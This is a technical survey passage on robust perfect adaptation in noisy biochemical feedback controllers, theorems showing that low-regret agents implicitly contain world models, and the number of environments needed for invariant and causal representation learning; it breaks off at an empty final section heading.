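One simulation followed 8,000 cells that each make messenger RNA and then protein, with a set-point of three protein molecules. At 25 seconds, the rate at which each RNA molecule makes protein was doubled. With the integral controller, the mean protein count rose and then returned to three. The mean of Z₁ has to fall from 3 to 1.5 to compensate for the doubling, so this controller's final state reflects the size of the disturbance. With a simpler feedback controller that had no integral, the mean protein count settled at a new level.

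### Why noise forces more structure

Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, proved that in noisy networks every controller of this kind must contain the antithetic motif. To succeed, the controller must make the mean of θX tend to μ for every starting state and every value of the remaining parameters, and it must do so with any controlled network for which the combined system is stable. Such a controller needs at least two species, one to encode the set-point and another to sense the output. It also needs an annihilation reaction that combines members of two opposed groups of species. It may have other parts as well.

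Noise-free networks don't need the motif, as the self-copying controller above shows. Suppose c = 20, γ = 1, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 1. In the noise-free equations, X and Z both settle at 10. When the model tracks individual molecules, chance decay eventually leaves no copies of Z. Only Z can make more Z, so Z never returns, and X then averages 20 instead of 10.

Even before Z dies out, its balance equation does not control the mean of X. For the mean of Z to stay constant, E[Z(k₁X − k₂)] must be zero. This fixes the Z-weighted mean of X, which differs from the ordinary mean if X and Z are correlated. Their correlation depends on the controlled network, which the designer doesn't know.

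An integrator for the mean must avoid such products. In the simplest case, one reaction raises a weighted total z at rate μ, a sensing reaction lowers it at rate θX, and every other reaction leaves it unchanged. The sensing reaction can't lower z by consuming a controller species, because its rate would then depend on that species too, so it must produce a species with a negative weight. This species and the positively weighted one produced at rate μ would accumulate forever unless some reaction removed them. To keep z unchanged, an annihilation reaction must remove them together.

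The success condition averages over molecular noise but requires success for every network, parameter value and starting state. Averaging lets the theorem apply to cells that never stop fluctuating. The structure is necessary because the same controller must work in all of these cases. If the condition covered only one network with known parameters, the cell would need no controller, because it could make X at a constant rate that gives the right mean.

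Averaging over parameters as well has little effect if the error must be zero, for much the same reason as in the linear internal model theorem. If some error is allowed, the motif may be unnecessary, because a cell can leave a rare enough disturbance uncorrected and still stay within the tolerance.

Growing cells cannot meet the exact condition with this motif, because growth dilutes Z₁ and Z₂. If dilution removes both at rate δ per molecule, the steady-state mean becomes

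E[X] = μ/θ − (δ/θ)(E[Z₁] − E[Z₂])

The second term changes with the disturbance, so the integral leaks. Aoki and colleagues' simulations suggested the error could be negligible in practice, and the circuit they built in bacteria came close to perfect adaptation over a limited range of outputs. *Robust control of biochemical reaction networks via stochastic morphing* (2019) points out that measurement errors can make perfect and near-perfect adaptation hard to tell apart. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and near-perfect adaptation good enough for a living cell.

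### What a fixed mean leaves free

A population can have the right mean while most of its cells fail. If 99% of cells have no copies of a protein and the rest have 300 each, the mean is three. The condition on one cell's time average rules out cells that stay at zero forever, but not long periods at zero between bursts.

In a gene-expression example by Briat and colleagues, the noise-free equations oscillate forever for some values of k and η, but with noise the population mean always converges. Briat and colleagues attribute this convergence to the noise itself. *Frequency spectra and the color of cellular noise* warns that single cells under antithetic control can have large oscillations for some parameter values, even though the population mean adapts.

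Biologists often measure the spread by the Fano factor, which is the variance divided by the mean. It is 1 for a protein that a cell makes at a constant rate and that decays at a constant rate per molecule. In that case, if the mean is three copies per cell, about 5% of cells have none. With the same mean but a Fano factor of 4, 25% of cells have none if the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model of protein counts.

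Aoki and colleagues note that the antithetic motif tends to increase the differences between cells. To see why, suppose Z₁ makes X directly, annihilation is fast, and Z₁ rarely runs out, so Z₁ is close to the difference D = Z₁ − Z₂. For the variance of D to stay constant, the covariance of X and D must equal E[X]. This is positive, so the controller tends to make more X when X is already high. The variance of X is then

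Var(X) = E[X] × (1 + k/γ)

where γ is again the decay rate of X. Weakening the actuation by lowering k reduces the extra noise, but the Fano factor never falls below 1.

A leak removes this constraint, so the covariance can become negative and the controller can make less X when X is high. The table compares three controllers with a mean of 1,000 molecules and γ = 1. Both feedback controllers have k = 0.1 and θ = 1,000, and the leaky one has δ = 1.

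| Control of X | Mean before disturbance | Mean after γ doubles | Fano factor before disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant production | 1,000 | 500 | 1 |
| Exact antithetic feedback | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Leaky antithetic feedback | 1,000 | 990 | 0.55 |

In this example, accepting a 1% error removes the trade-off between an accurate mean and a small spread. Increasing θ and μ together reduces the error further, while the Fano factor stays close to (γ + k)/(γ + δ), or 0.55, as long as Z₁ rarely runs out. However, this requires a very high turnover of controller molecules. The leaky controller makes about 1,000 molecules of Z₂ for every molecule of X during the average lifetime of X.

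Designers can also make reducing the spread a separate goal. Filo, Kumar and Khammash (2022), in *A hierarchy of biomolecular proportional-integral-derivative feedback controllers for robust perfect adaptation*, list variance reduction alongside exact adaptation, stability and a good transient response. They give their controllers extra terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change, as engineers do with ordinary integral controllers.

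### Controlling the spread directly

Dongju Lim and co-authors published a noise-sensing controller in *Nature Communications* in December 2025. The team's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Mathematicians Tame Cellular “Noise” to Control Life at the Single-Cell Level*, compares controlling only the mean to a shower that averages 40°C by alternating between freezing and boiling water.

In the usual antithetic controller, single molecules of the output produce the sensing species. In the new one, two output molecules must first bind together. A cell with X molecules has X(X − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the rate of this reaction carries information about the average of X², not just the average of X. The sensing species then breaks down the molecule that drives production of the output. If the mean of X is m and the mean of X(X − 1) is s, then

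Var(X) = s + m − m²

Fixing both means therefore fixes the variance. The press release reports that the model can hold the mean and the noise steady under changing conditions, with a Fano factor as low as 1, and describes this level as commonly regarded as a fundamental limit. Production at a constant rate also gives a Fano factor of 1, and the leaky controller above goes below it, but needs a high turnover to do so.

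The team tested the design in simulations of *E. coli*'s DNA repair system. About 20% of the simulated bacteria failed to activate repair because of noise and died. With the noise controller, the figure fell to 7%.

Even a fixed mean and variance don't determine what fraction of cells fail. Suppose a cell fails when it has ten or fewer copies of a protein whose mean and variance are both 20. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds one tail of a distribution from its mean and variance, allows up to 20/(20 + 10²), or 17%, of cells to fail. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, only about 1% do. To guarantee a failure rate below 17% without knowing the distribution, a designer would have to reduce the variance further, raise the mean or control the lower tail.

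## Agents with low regret: bounds for every task and bounds on average

An agent may face many tasks, unlike a regulator in a cell or a greenhouse, which has one target. Some theorems assume a bound on an agent's regret on every task in a class and show that its choices then reveal a model of its environment. Nayebi's theorems assume a bound only on the average regret over a family of tests. They reach similar conclusions, but only for cases with enough coverage, which is the probability that the tests give to those cases.

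### Finding where a policy switches

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which has no effect on the environment. The agent's utility depends on the decision and on variables it may not observe. Its regret must be at most δ after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, for example by fixing it at one value. The agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to detect the change for itself must know at least as much.

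The proof looks for the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. Consider again the grower who sets the heat at dusk, where the high setting saves the crop only in a frost and the low setting saves it only on an ordinary night. A surviving crop is worth 1 and a dead one 0. An observer who knows these payoffs wants to find p, the probability of frost under a clear sky. With probability q, the observer clears the sky and leaves the rest to nature, and otherwise the observer forces a frost. The overall probability of frost is then 1 − q + qp. The grower knows q, and the best setting changes from high to low when this probability falls below one half, which happens at

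q* = 1 / (2(1 − p))

If the grower switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.2. The observer can repeat the procedure with a cloudy sky, and if the answer differs, the sky influences frost. In their proof, Richens and Everitt apply the same method to every variable that affects the utility, starting from the direct causes and working backwards.

Regret makes the switching point less precise. In this example, it can lie anywhere between (1 − δ)q* and (1 + δ)q*. If δ is 0.1, the estimate of p under a clear sky can range from 0.11 to 0.27. If the true value under a cloudy sky is 0.05, the estimate there can range from 0 to 0.14. These ranges overlap, so the observer may miss the sky's influence. If δ is 0.01, both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, so the observer can detect the influence. Richens and Everitt include a causal link only when the error ranges don't overlap, so their method can miss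 weak links but doesn't add false ones.

The condition applies however rare frost is in nature, because it includes mixtures in which nine nights in ten bring frost. A grower who always chose the low setting would save the crop on only 10% of those nights instead of 90%, a regret of 0.8. The grower can still be wrong about how often frost occurs. Suppose a clear sky brings frost one night in 1,000, and the grower acts as if it never does. The grower switches at q = 0.5 instead of 0.5005, and the regret is at most 0.001 in every mixture of clear skies and forced frosts. The worst-case bound therefore requires the grower to respond to frost, but to know its natural frequency only to within about δ.

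Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments. Each had a decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, one of which influenced the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse option was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the options before any intervention, the method found the direction of influence in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an easy test of causal discovery because there are only two possible directions, but it shows that the method can work despite large regret.

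### Goals that count successes

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The agent sees the environment's state and follows a deterministic policy. The model they recover consists of transition probabilities, each the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two predictions. Suppose a burner lights with probability 0.7 on each attempt. The agent must make ten attempts, and its first action commits it to either "at most r attempts succeed" or "more than r attempts succeed". When r is 6, the second prediction is more likely to be right, with a probability of 0.65. When r is 7, the first is more likely, with a probability of 0.62, so an optimal agent switches its choice. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the burner lights with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74,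 and more attempts would narrow this range.

For an agent with failure rate at most δ on every goal with up to n sub-goals, the error in the recovered probability satisfies

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where p is the true probability. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for p = 0.5 and 0.0047 for p = 0.001. In the second case the possible error is nearly five times p itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with some regret or a limited goal depth need not learn every rare transition. In the counting goals, a one-in-1,000 event has no effect on the best choice until there are at least 693 attempts. With fewer attempts, the event will probably not happen at all, so an optimal agent chooses as if it were impossible.

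Other goals in the class are more sensitive to rare events. Suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin, and its goal is either to see frost tonight or to toss eleven heads in a row. If frost has a probability of 0.001, it is about twice as likely as eleven heads. An agent that treated frost as impossible would choose the coin, succeed about half as often as it could, and so violate a bound of δ = 0.1, because the bound is relative to the best achievable probability, even when that probability is tiny. In an average over goals, the mistake would count only in proportion to the weight of such goals.

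The depth of the goals also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns only the result of the next action, even an optimal agent's choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work.

The proof needs only about n goals for each transition, far fewer than the theorem's condition covers. To test what happens when the condition fails, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth and amount of training they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case regret was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 4%. This suggested that low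 average regret might be enough to recover an accurate model.

### Regret as the price of a wrong bet

Nayebi, in work published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, proved a result of this kind. The main step concerns a single bet. An agent bets for or against an event with probability u, and it may choose at random. Let w be the probability that it makes the worse bet, and let the margin m be the distance between u and one half. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, so the agent wins with probability ½ + m − 2mw. Regret here is the shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable probability:

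regret = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Regret is therefore the probability of a wrong bet times a factor that depends only on the margin. If u is 0.75, the margin is 0.25 and the factor is 2/3. An agent that always bets the wrong way wins 25% of the time instead of 75%, so its regret is 2/3. If u is 0.51, the factor is only 0.04, so an agent can often get such close bets wrong and still have low regret.

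Nayebi applies this lemma to the counting goals of Richens and colleagues. The theorem averages regret over every combination of state, action, next state and threshold r, all with equal weight. For each transition, the observer adds up the probabilities with which the agent chooses "more than r", which gives an estimate of the typical number of successes. Bets with thresholds near that number have small margins, so regret hardly constrains them, but they are a small fraction of all thresholds when there are many attempts. For the remaining bets, the lemma limits how often the agent can be wrong. With n attempts and any margin g between 0 and ½, the result is

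average model error ≤ t/√n + (average regret)/c + a term of order 1/n

where c = 4g/(1 + 2g) and t = √[(1 + 2g)/(1 − 2g)]. If g is 0.25, n is 10,000 and the average regret is 0.001, the first two terms are 0.017 and 0.0015. Most of the possible error then comes from the limited number of attempts, not from the agent's regret.

The bound does not depend on the number of goals in the family, and the agent may fail completely at some of them. Nayebi also argues that the recovered model reaches the same level of causal knowledge as Richens and Everitt's, under a weaker assumption. Both models predict the effects of interventions, but they cover different interventions. Nayebi's model predicts what happens after each of the agent's actions but, as Nayebi acknowledges, generally doesn't identify causal relations between parts of the same state. For example, it might predict tomorrow's sky and frost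 correctly without showing whether the sky influences the frost. Richens and Everitt's model does show this, so Nayebi's theorem is closer to an average-case version of the result on goals.

### Coverage in place of "every"

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Nayebi's average gives each combination 1/2,000 of the tests, so a state that arises once in a million steps of use counts as much as any other. This is why an average-case condition can imply anything about rare states. If the tests instead matched how often each combination occurs in use, that state would contribute almost nothing to the average.

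Even with equal weights, the agent can be completely wrong about a single action. Suppose an action in one state always leads to one next state, but the agent bets as if it always led to another. The agent is wrong on nearly every test for two of the 2,000 combinations, which adds just under 0.001 to its average regret. An average-regret limit of 0.001 allows this mistake, even if the action shuts off the gas to the greenhouse heater. Richens and colleagues' worst-case condition rules it out for any δ below 1.

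Nayebi's theorem for partly hidden environments makes the role of coverage explicit. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and an event that the agent might then observe. The agent bets on the event, given its history of actions and observations so far. Let q be the share of tests, weighted by how often each history occurs in the evaluation, that have a margin of at least g. On these clear-cut tests,

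average probability of a wrong bet ≤ (average regret) / (q × c)

If g is 0.25, c is 2/3. With an average regret of 0.001, the bound is:

| Share of clear-cut tests, q | Bound on the probability of a wrong bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 |

The last value says nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. The bound stops being informative once q falls to 0.0015.

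Even when q is large, an agent can fail every test of a rare kind, because the bound is an average over all clear-cut tests. The same derivation works for any subset of them, with q replaced by the subset's share. Suppose every test is clear-cut, but only one in 1,000 concerns frost, and those have a margin of 0.25. An agent that loses no other bets can bet the wrong way on every frost test and still have an average regret of 0.00067. An average-case condition fails to rule out the one-burner heater for the same reason. An evaluator can lower the bound for frost tests to 0.015 by making frost the subject of one test in ten, but only if they know that frost matters. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

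Nayebi also assumes that each of the two answers is clearly right in a non-negligible share of tests. Otherwise an agent could have low regret while always giving the same answer, like the constant regulators that satisfy the good regulator theorem. Suppose again that the evening forecast rules out frost on 49 days in 50 and gives a 5% chance on the remaining day. "No frost" is the best bet every day, with a margin of at least 0.45, so an agent that ignores the forecast and always bets on "no frost" has no regret.

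Bets of this kind show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet on every test. Recovering the probabilities requires tests that offer the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent's choices across many such lotteries show roughly what the event's probability is. With K lotteries for each event, whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For 20 lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.05.

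This finer test can detect an agent that ignores the forecast, but the penalty is small. The lowest of the 20 lotteries has a 2.5% chance of winning. On a day with a 5% chance of frost, betting on frost is twice as good as taking that lottery, so taking the lottery has a regret of one half. Only one test in 1,000 combines such a day with that lottery, so ignoring the forecast adds 0.0005 to the average regret.

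### Randomised agents under a worst-case condition

Nayebi's theorems allow randomised agents and also average over tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows randomised agents but keeps the regret bound on every goal, which separates the effects of the two changes. The recovered probabilities still converge to the true ones at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts, but δ must now be below one half.

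An agent can toss a coin to choose between the two predictions in a counting goal. It then succeeds with probability one half whatever the transition probability is, which is at least half the best agent's success probability. It therefore meets the bound at δ = 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing about its environment. A deterministic agent must choose one prediction, so its choices are informative for any δ below 1. With 100 attempts and a true probability of 0.5, Cifuentes's formula gives an error of at most 0.08 when δ is 0.1 and 0.14 when δ is 0.45.

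Cifuentes also requires the bound to hold on fewer goals. For deterministic agents, goals that offer only two sequences of sub-goals are enough, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row. With these goals, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n. The condition is still worst-case, because the agent must meet the bound on every goal in this smaller set.

The result for randomised agents extends to environments whose state the agent cannot see, and even to an agent that sees nothing. This is possible because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing its environment. For a counting goal, the agent can choose the more likely prediction and then act at random until it has made enough attempts. It may achieve the goal without knowing it. Cifuentes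 notes that the theorem might fail if delay were penalised.

### What an agent must remember

Nayebi's tests for partly hidden environments refer only to observations, and they lead to a theorem about memory. Two histories can end in the same observation, as when two evenings look alike but only one followed a frost warning at noon. A test separates them if its event has a probability of at least ½ + g after one history and at most ½ − g after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet with the same probabilities. Its chances of a wrong bet after the two histories therefore add up to 1, and its average regret over the two is at least c/2.

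Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of histories has the same memory and that a randomly chosen test separates it. Then

average regret ≥ A × c/2

If g is 0.25, an average regret of 0.001 allows A to be as high as 0.003. So an agent with no other regret can forget the noon warning if the warning matters in fewer than 0.3% of the combinations of histories and tests. Wentworth's earlier theorem about memory required exactly optimal play, whereas this one gives a limit for any level of regret.

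The theorem requires an agent's memory to distinguish certain histories. A complete transcript of everything the agent has seen distinguishes all histories, so the agent doesn't have to summarise its history as a belief about hidden states. To show that two agents must have equivalent memories, Nayebi adds the assumption that neither stores any distinction that is unnecessary for the clear-cut bets.

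The theorems about transition probabilities have a similar limitation. They reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, and a lookup table could produce the same choices. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows the model is present in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Under either a worst-case or an average-case condition, low regret therefore constrains what information the policy contains but not which mechanism uses it.

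### Hidden domains and uniform success

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* returns to a worst-case condition, in a theorem about memory. The agent acts in one of several domains, which can respond differently to the same action, and has to infer from experience which domain it is in. It must be near-optimal for every goal in every domain. Suppose two domains require different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal agent is likely to pass through that state. Then the agent's memory when it arrives there must have different probability distributions in the two domains.

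The size of the difference depends on the regret. Suppose the agent is certain to reach the shared state, the right action is better by 1, and discounting is negligible. Then, if the regret is 0.1 in each domain, the total variation distance between the distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event) is at least 0.8.

The paper also proves that a memory can determine approximate transition probabilities, but this needs the strong extra assumption that the memory is already good enough to predict the values of certain one-step goals. These values are averages over the next state, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

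An experiment in ForkWorld, a small simulated world, illustrates the theorem about separate memories. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent must reach the upper or lower end. The up and down controls work normally in one domain and are swapped in the other. A network without memory reached the correct end in 19% of trials, although choosing an arm at random would succeed in 50%. It often hesitated at the fork or went back into the corridor. A network that saw a short window of recent states and actions succeeded in 88% of trials, and two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded in 75% and 78%. A network without memory that received the domain as an input always succeeded.

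The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each network's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was no better than chance for any network. After the networks had tried one arm and returned, its accuracy was 97% to 100% for those with memory and still 50% for the one without.

This supports the general idea but does not test the theorem directly. The theorem defines regret relative to the best policy for a known domain, and that policy passes the fork only once. The corridor gives no clue about the domain, so no agent can know it on the first visit, and therefore none can meet the theorem's regret bound in ForkWorld. The separation appears only on later visits to the fork.

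The overall success rates also give the two domains equal weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would learn to recognise a rare domain. The theorem's condition requires the agent to do well in every domain, however rare. If the condition instead limited only the average regret across domains, and allowed some, an agent could fail in a rare enough domain and wouldn't need to remember which domain it was in.

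## How many environments are needed to identify causal structure

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an agent does well under every local intervention, but a learning algorithm usually has data from only a few environments, such as different hospitals, laboratories or years. A causal relation between two variables stays the same in every environment if nothing interferes with the mechanism, but a coincidental relation can change. For example, an image classifier may learn that cows stand on grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Ideally, a learner would keep only the relations that hold in every possible environment, but it must rule out the others using the environments it has.

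The number of environments needed ranges from two to more than the number of variables, depending on the assumptions. In most of the theorems, each environment counts the same regardless of how much data it supplies, but a rare environment has little effect on the average loss.

### One cause and one effect

Suppose a grower wants to predict the temperature Y inside an unheated greenhouse from the outside temperature X and the reading Z of a cheap indoor sensor. All three are deviations from their averages:

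Y = X + ε

Z = aY + η

Here X, ε and η are independent and have variance 1. X is a cause of Y, and Z is an effect of Y. The sensor's sensitivity a is 1 in the first greenhouse and 2 in the second. Least squares, which chooses the weights with the lowest mean squared error, gives these results:

| Predictors | Weights, first greenhouse | Weights, second greenhouse | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
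| Outside temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Sensor | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 and 0.22 |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.2 |

If the grower pools equal amounts of data from the two greenhouses, least squares gives each predictor a weight of 0.4. The mean squared error is 0.4, compared with 1 for the outside temperature alone, because the sensor carries information about ε. But in a greenhouse where the sensor is wired backwards (a = −1), the pooled rule's error is 3.12, while the error from the outside temperature alone is still 1. The grower can detect the problem in advance by comparing the first two greenhouses, because the weights differ between them whenever the sensor is among the predictors.

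Minimising the larger of the two errors doesn't help, because the resulting rule gives each predictor a weight of 0.5 and so relies on the sensor even more than the pooled rule does. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under technical conditions, minimising the largest loss over the training environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their losses. A worst-case condition over all possible sensitivities is much stronger, because any non-zero weight on the sensor makes the error grow without limit as a grows. Only a rule that ignores the sensor can satisfy it.

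### Interventions that reveal every direct cause

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical method. For every subset of the predictors, the method tests whether the regression weights and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. It then returns the variables common to all subsets that pass. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% the result contains only direct causes, however few environments there are, though it may be empty.

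For the two greenhouses above, the intersection of the sets that pass the test is empty. The outside temperature passes, but so does the empty set, because changing the sensor does not affect the distribution of Y. The comparison shows that the sensor is not a cause of Y, but it does not show that the outside temperature is one. A third environment with more variable weather would change the variance of Y, so the empty set would fail the test.

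For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all direct causes of Y if there is one undisturbed environment and a separate intervention on each variable other than Y. With p predictors, this requires p + 1 environments. Each intervention must either fix its variable at a value other than its mean or change the variable's noise, and none may act on Y.

One intervention per variable is enough because any set that omits a cause has a prediction error that depends on some of the predictors. Intervening on whichever of these comes last in the causal order changes its contribution to the error but not the others' contributions, so the set fails the test.

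Two environments are enough if the second independently disturbs the noise in every predictor, because the prediction error of any set of predictors that omits a cause then includes some of the disturbed noise. For almost all parameter values, two are also enough if the only intervention is on the last direct cause in the causal order and every other direct cause directly influences that one.

The choice of test also matters. A faster version of the method fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the errors across environments. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which a misleading predictor has a slope of 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. The pooled slope is 0.5, and its errors have a variance of 2.25 in both environments. The faster test therefore accepts both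 this predictor and the true cause, so the method returns nothing. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a separate regression to each environment and compare the weights and errors.

### Why learned features need more environments

The direct causes may not be among the measured variables. For example, no single pixel makes an image a picture of a cow. Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, therefore learns features from the raw data. It requires the same predictor on these features to be optimal in every training environment. Among the pairs of features and predictor that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest average loss.

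This search covers combinations of variables, so more misleading rules can pass. In the greenhouse example, one such rule uses the single feature Z − X, the sensor reading minus the outside temperature. Its least-squares slope is 0.5 in both greenhouses, so it passes, and its average error is 1, the same as for the outside temperature alone. A third greenhouse with a = 3 would rule it out, because the slope there is 0.36. With three different sensitivities, no linear rule that uses the sensor can pass.

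Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in the linear case, with d measured variables and r independent learned features, slightly more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments are enough. With 100 variables and 10 features, this is just over 100 environments. Each environment adds an equation that the features must satisfy, which removes one degree of freedom. They call the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

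Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a classification model in which the average values of invariant features depend only on the label, while those of k misleading features depend on both the label and the environment. The learner observes a linear mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from each environment. Outside degenerate cases, invariant risk minimisation finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than k environments.

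The threshold comes from counting equations. A learner can add up the misleading features with weights that make the same classifier optimal in every environment. Each environment imposes one linear equation on the k weights, so suitable weights exist if there are k environments or fewer. The resulting feature contains extra information about the label, so it lowers the training loss and the method selects it. The exact threshold depends on the model, since the greenhouse example needed three environments to rule out one sensor.

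In the nonlinear case, exceeding this threshold does not guarantee success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features close to the training environments and uses the misleading ones everywhere else. With 1,000 misleading features, one version differs from the best invariant predictor on at most about 3 in 10¹⁴ training inputs. The penalty for violating invariance is an average over the training data, so these rare differences barely change it. In an environment far from the training ones, the predictor uses the misleading features on almost every input, and it is nearly always wrong if their correlations with the label are strongly reversed there.

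### A logarithmic number of environments

In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) use more of the information in each environment. They assume that the covariances of the misleading features include a random component that differs between environments. Their algorithm looks for combinations of features whose covariances, given the label, match across a small group of environments. Matching r combinations gives about r² equations per environment instead of one.

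Each group of environments lets the algorithm discard a constant fraction of the remaining misleading dimensions. If it discards half each time, 1,000 dimensions take about ten rounds, so the number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the number of dimensions. The algorithm uses a new group in each round because a misleading combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next.

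Under the same assumption, invariant risk minimisation can still fail unless there are more environments than misleading dimensions. Training on average loss can fail too. In Chen and colleagues' example, any linear classifier that is accurate enough on the training environments is wrong at least half the time when the averages of the misleading features are reversed. In the same paper, they describe another algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it extremely brittle because it relies on the details of their model.

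### Failures that more environments may not fix

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied a simplified version of a test by Arjovsky and colleagues in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label. The digit's shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. When the colour disagrees 90% of the time, the losses are:

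| Predictor | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ideal invariant predictor | 0.18 |
| Lowest average training loss | 0.28 |
| Practical version of invariant risk minimisation | 0.38 |

The practical version checks only whether rescaling the predictor's output would reduce the loss in any environment, and some misleading predictors pass this check. Adding any number of environments in which the colour disagrees less than 28% of the time does not change which predictor it chooses. It chooses the invariant predictor only if the rate of disagreement, averaged across the training environments, is between about 29% and 71%.

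The full condition works in this example with any two different environments. But when data are limited, sampling error can break exact invariance. In a similar example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues shifted the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate this error. After the shift, the only predictor that counted as exactly invariant under the practical version was one that always output zero. A soft penalty can tolerate such errors, but someone has to choose its strength.

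*The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, a 2022 reply, requires the average prediction for each label to match across environments. In one of its two coloured-digit tests, it reports a test loss of 0.29 for the best version of its method, compared with 0.47 for the best version of invariant risk minimisation, 0.73 for average-loss training and 0.24 for an ideal reference predictor. In the other test, the improvement was smaller, with a loss of 0.64 compared with 0.69 for invariant risk minimisation.

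### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning aims to recover all the hidden variables behind a set of measurements and the causal links between them. Data from a single environment without interventions are not enough, even in the linear case, because a model with independent hidden variables fits equally well. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) proves that one intervention per hidden variable is sufficient in its linear setting and, in the worst case, necessary. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) proves that, with nonlinear mixing, d − 1 interventions on single variables are too few for d hidden variables. If no intervention targets a variable alone, a learner can blend it with others without worsening the fit.

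According to *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023), two interventions per hidden variable are enough to identify the causal structure, without restrictions on the causal model or on how the measurements mix the variables. Each intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. Comparing two such interventions on the same variable cancels the mechanisms of all the other variables, so the remaining difference depends on that variable alone. If one dataset comes from the system without any intervention, the difference can also depend on the variable's causes. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that for two hidden variables, one intervention on each plus data without interventions can still be enough under extra assumptions.

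Weaker interventions require more environments. If an intervention fixes a hidden variable at one value, the learned variable must be constant on those data, but it can behave almost arbitrarily elsewhere. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) therefore uses several fixed values per variable when the mixing has little structure. Other interventions change how strongly a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence. A variable with many causes may then need many interventions, and *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) proves that the total can grow as d² in the worst case.

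If each environment can intervene on several variables at once, the number of environments needed can grow only logarithmically with the number of variables. Suppose each of 1,000 hidden variables has a different ten-digit binary code. The first environment disturbs all the variables whose first digit is 1, the second disturbs those whose second digit is 1, and so on. After ten environments, no two variables have the same pattern of disturbances. If ten more environments disturb the variables whose corresponding digit is 0, each variable in any pair is disturbed at least once without the other.

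*Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) reports that such a set of 20 interventions is enough for linear mixing if the interventions set variables to fixed values, but may not be enough if they assign random values. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its own assumptions, a number of environments proportional to log d can be enough even when the learner doesn't know which variables each environment disturbs. In general, the number can't grow more slowly than log d, even when all variables are observed and the interventions are known.

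### The cost of searching for invariance

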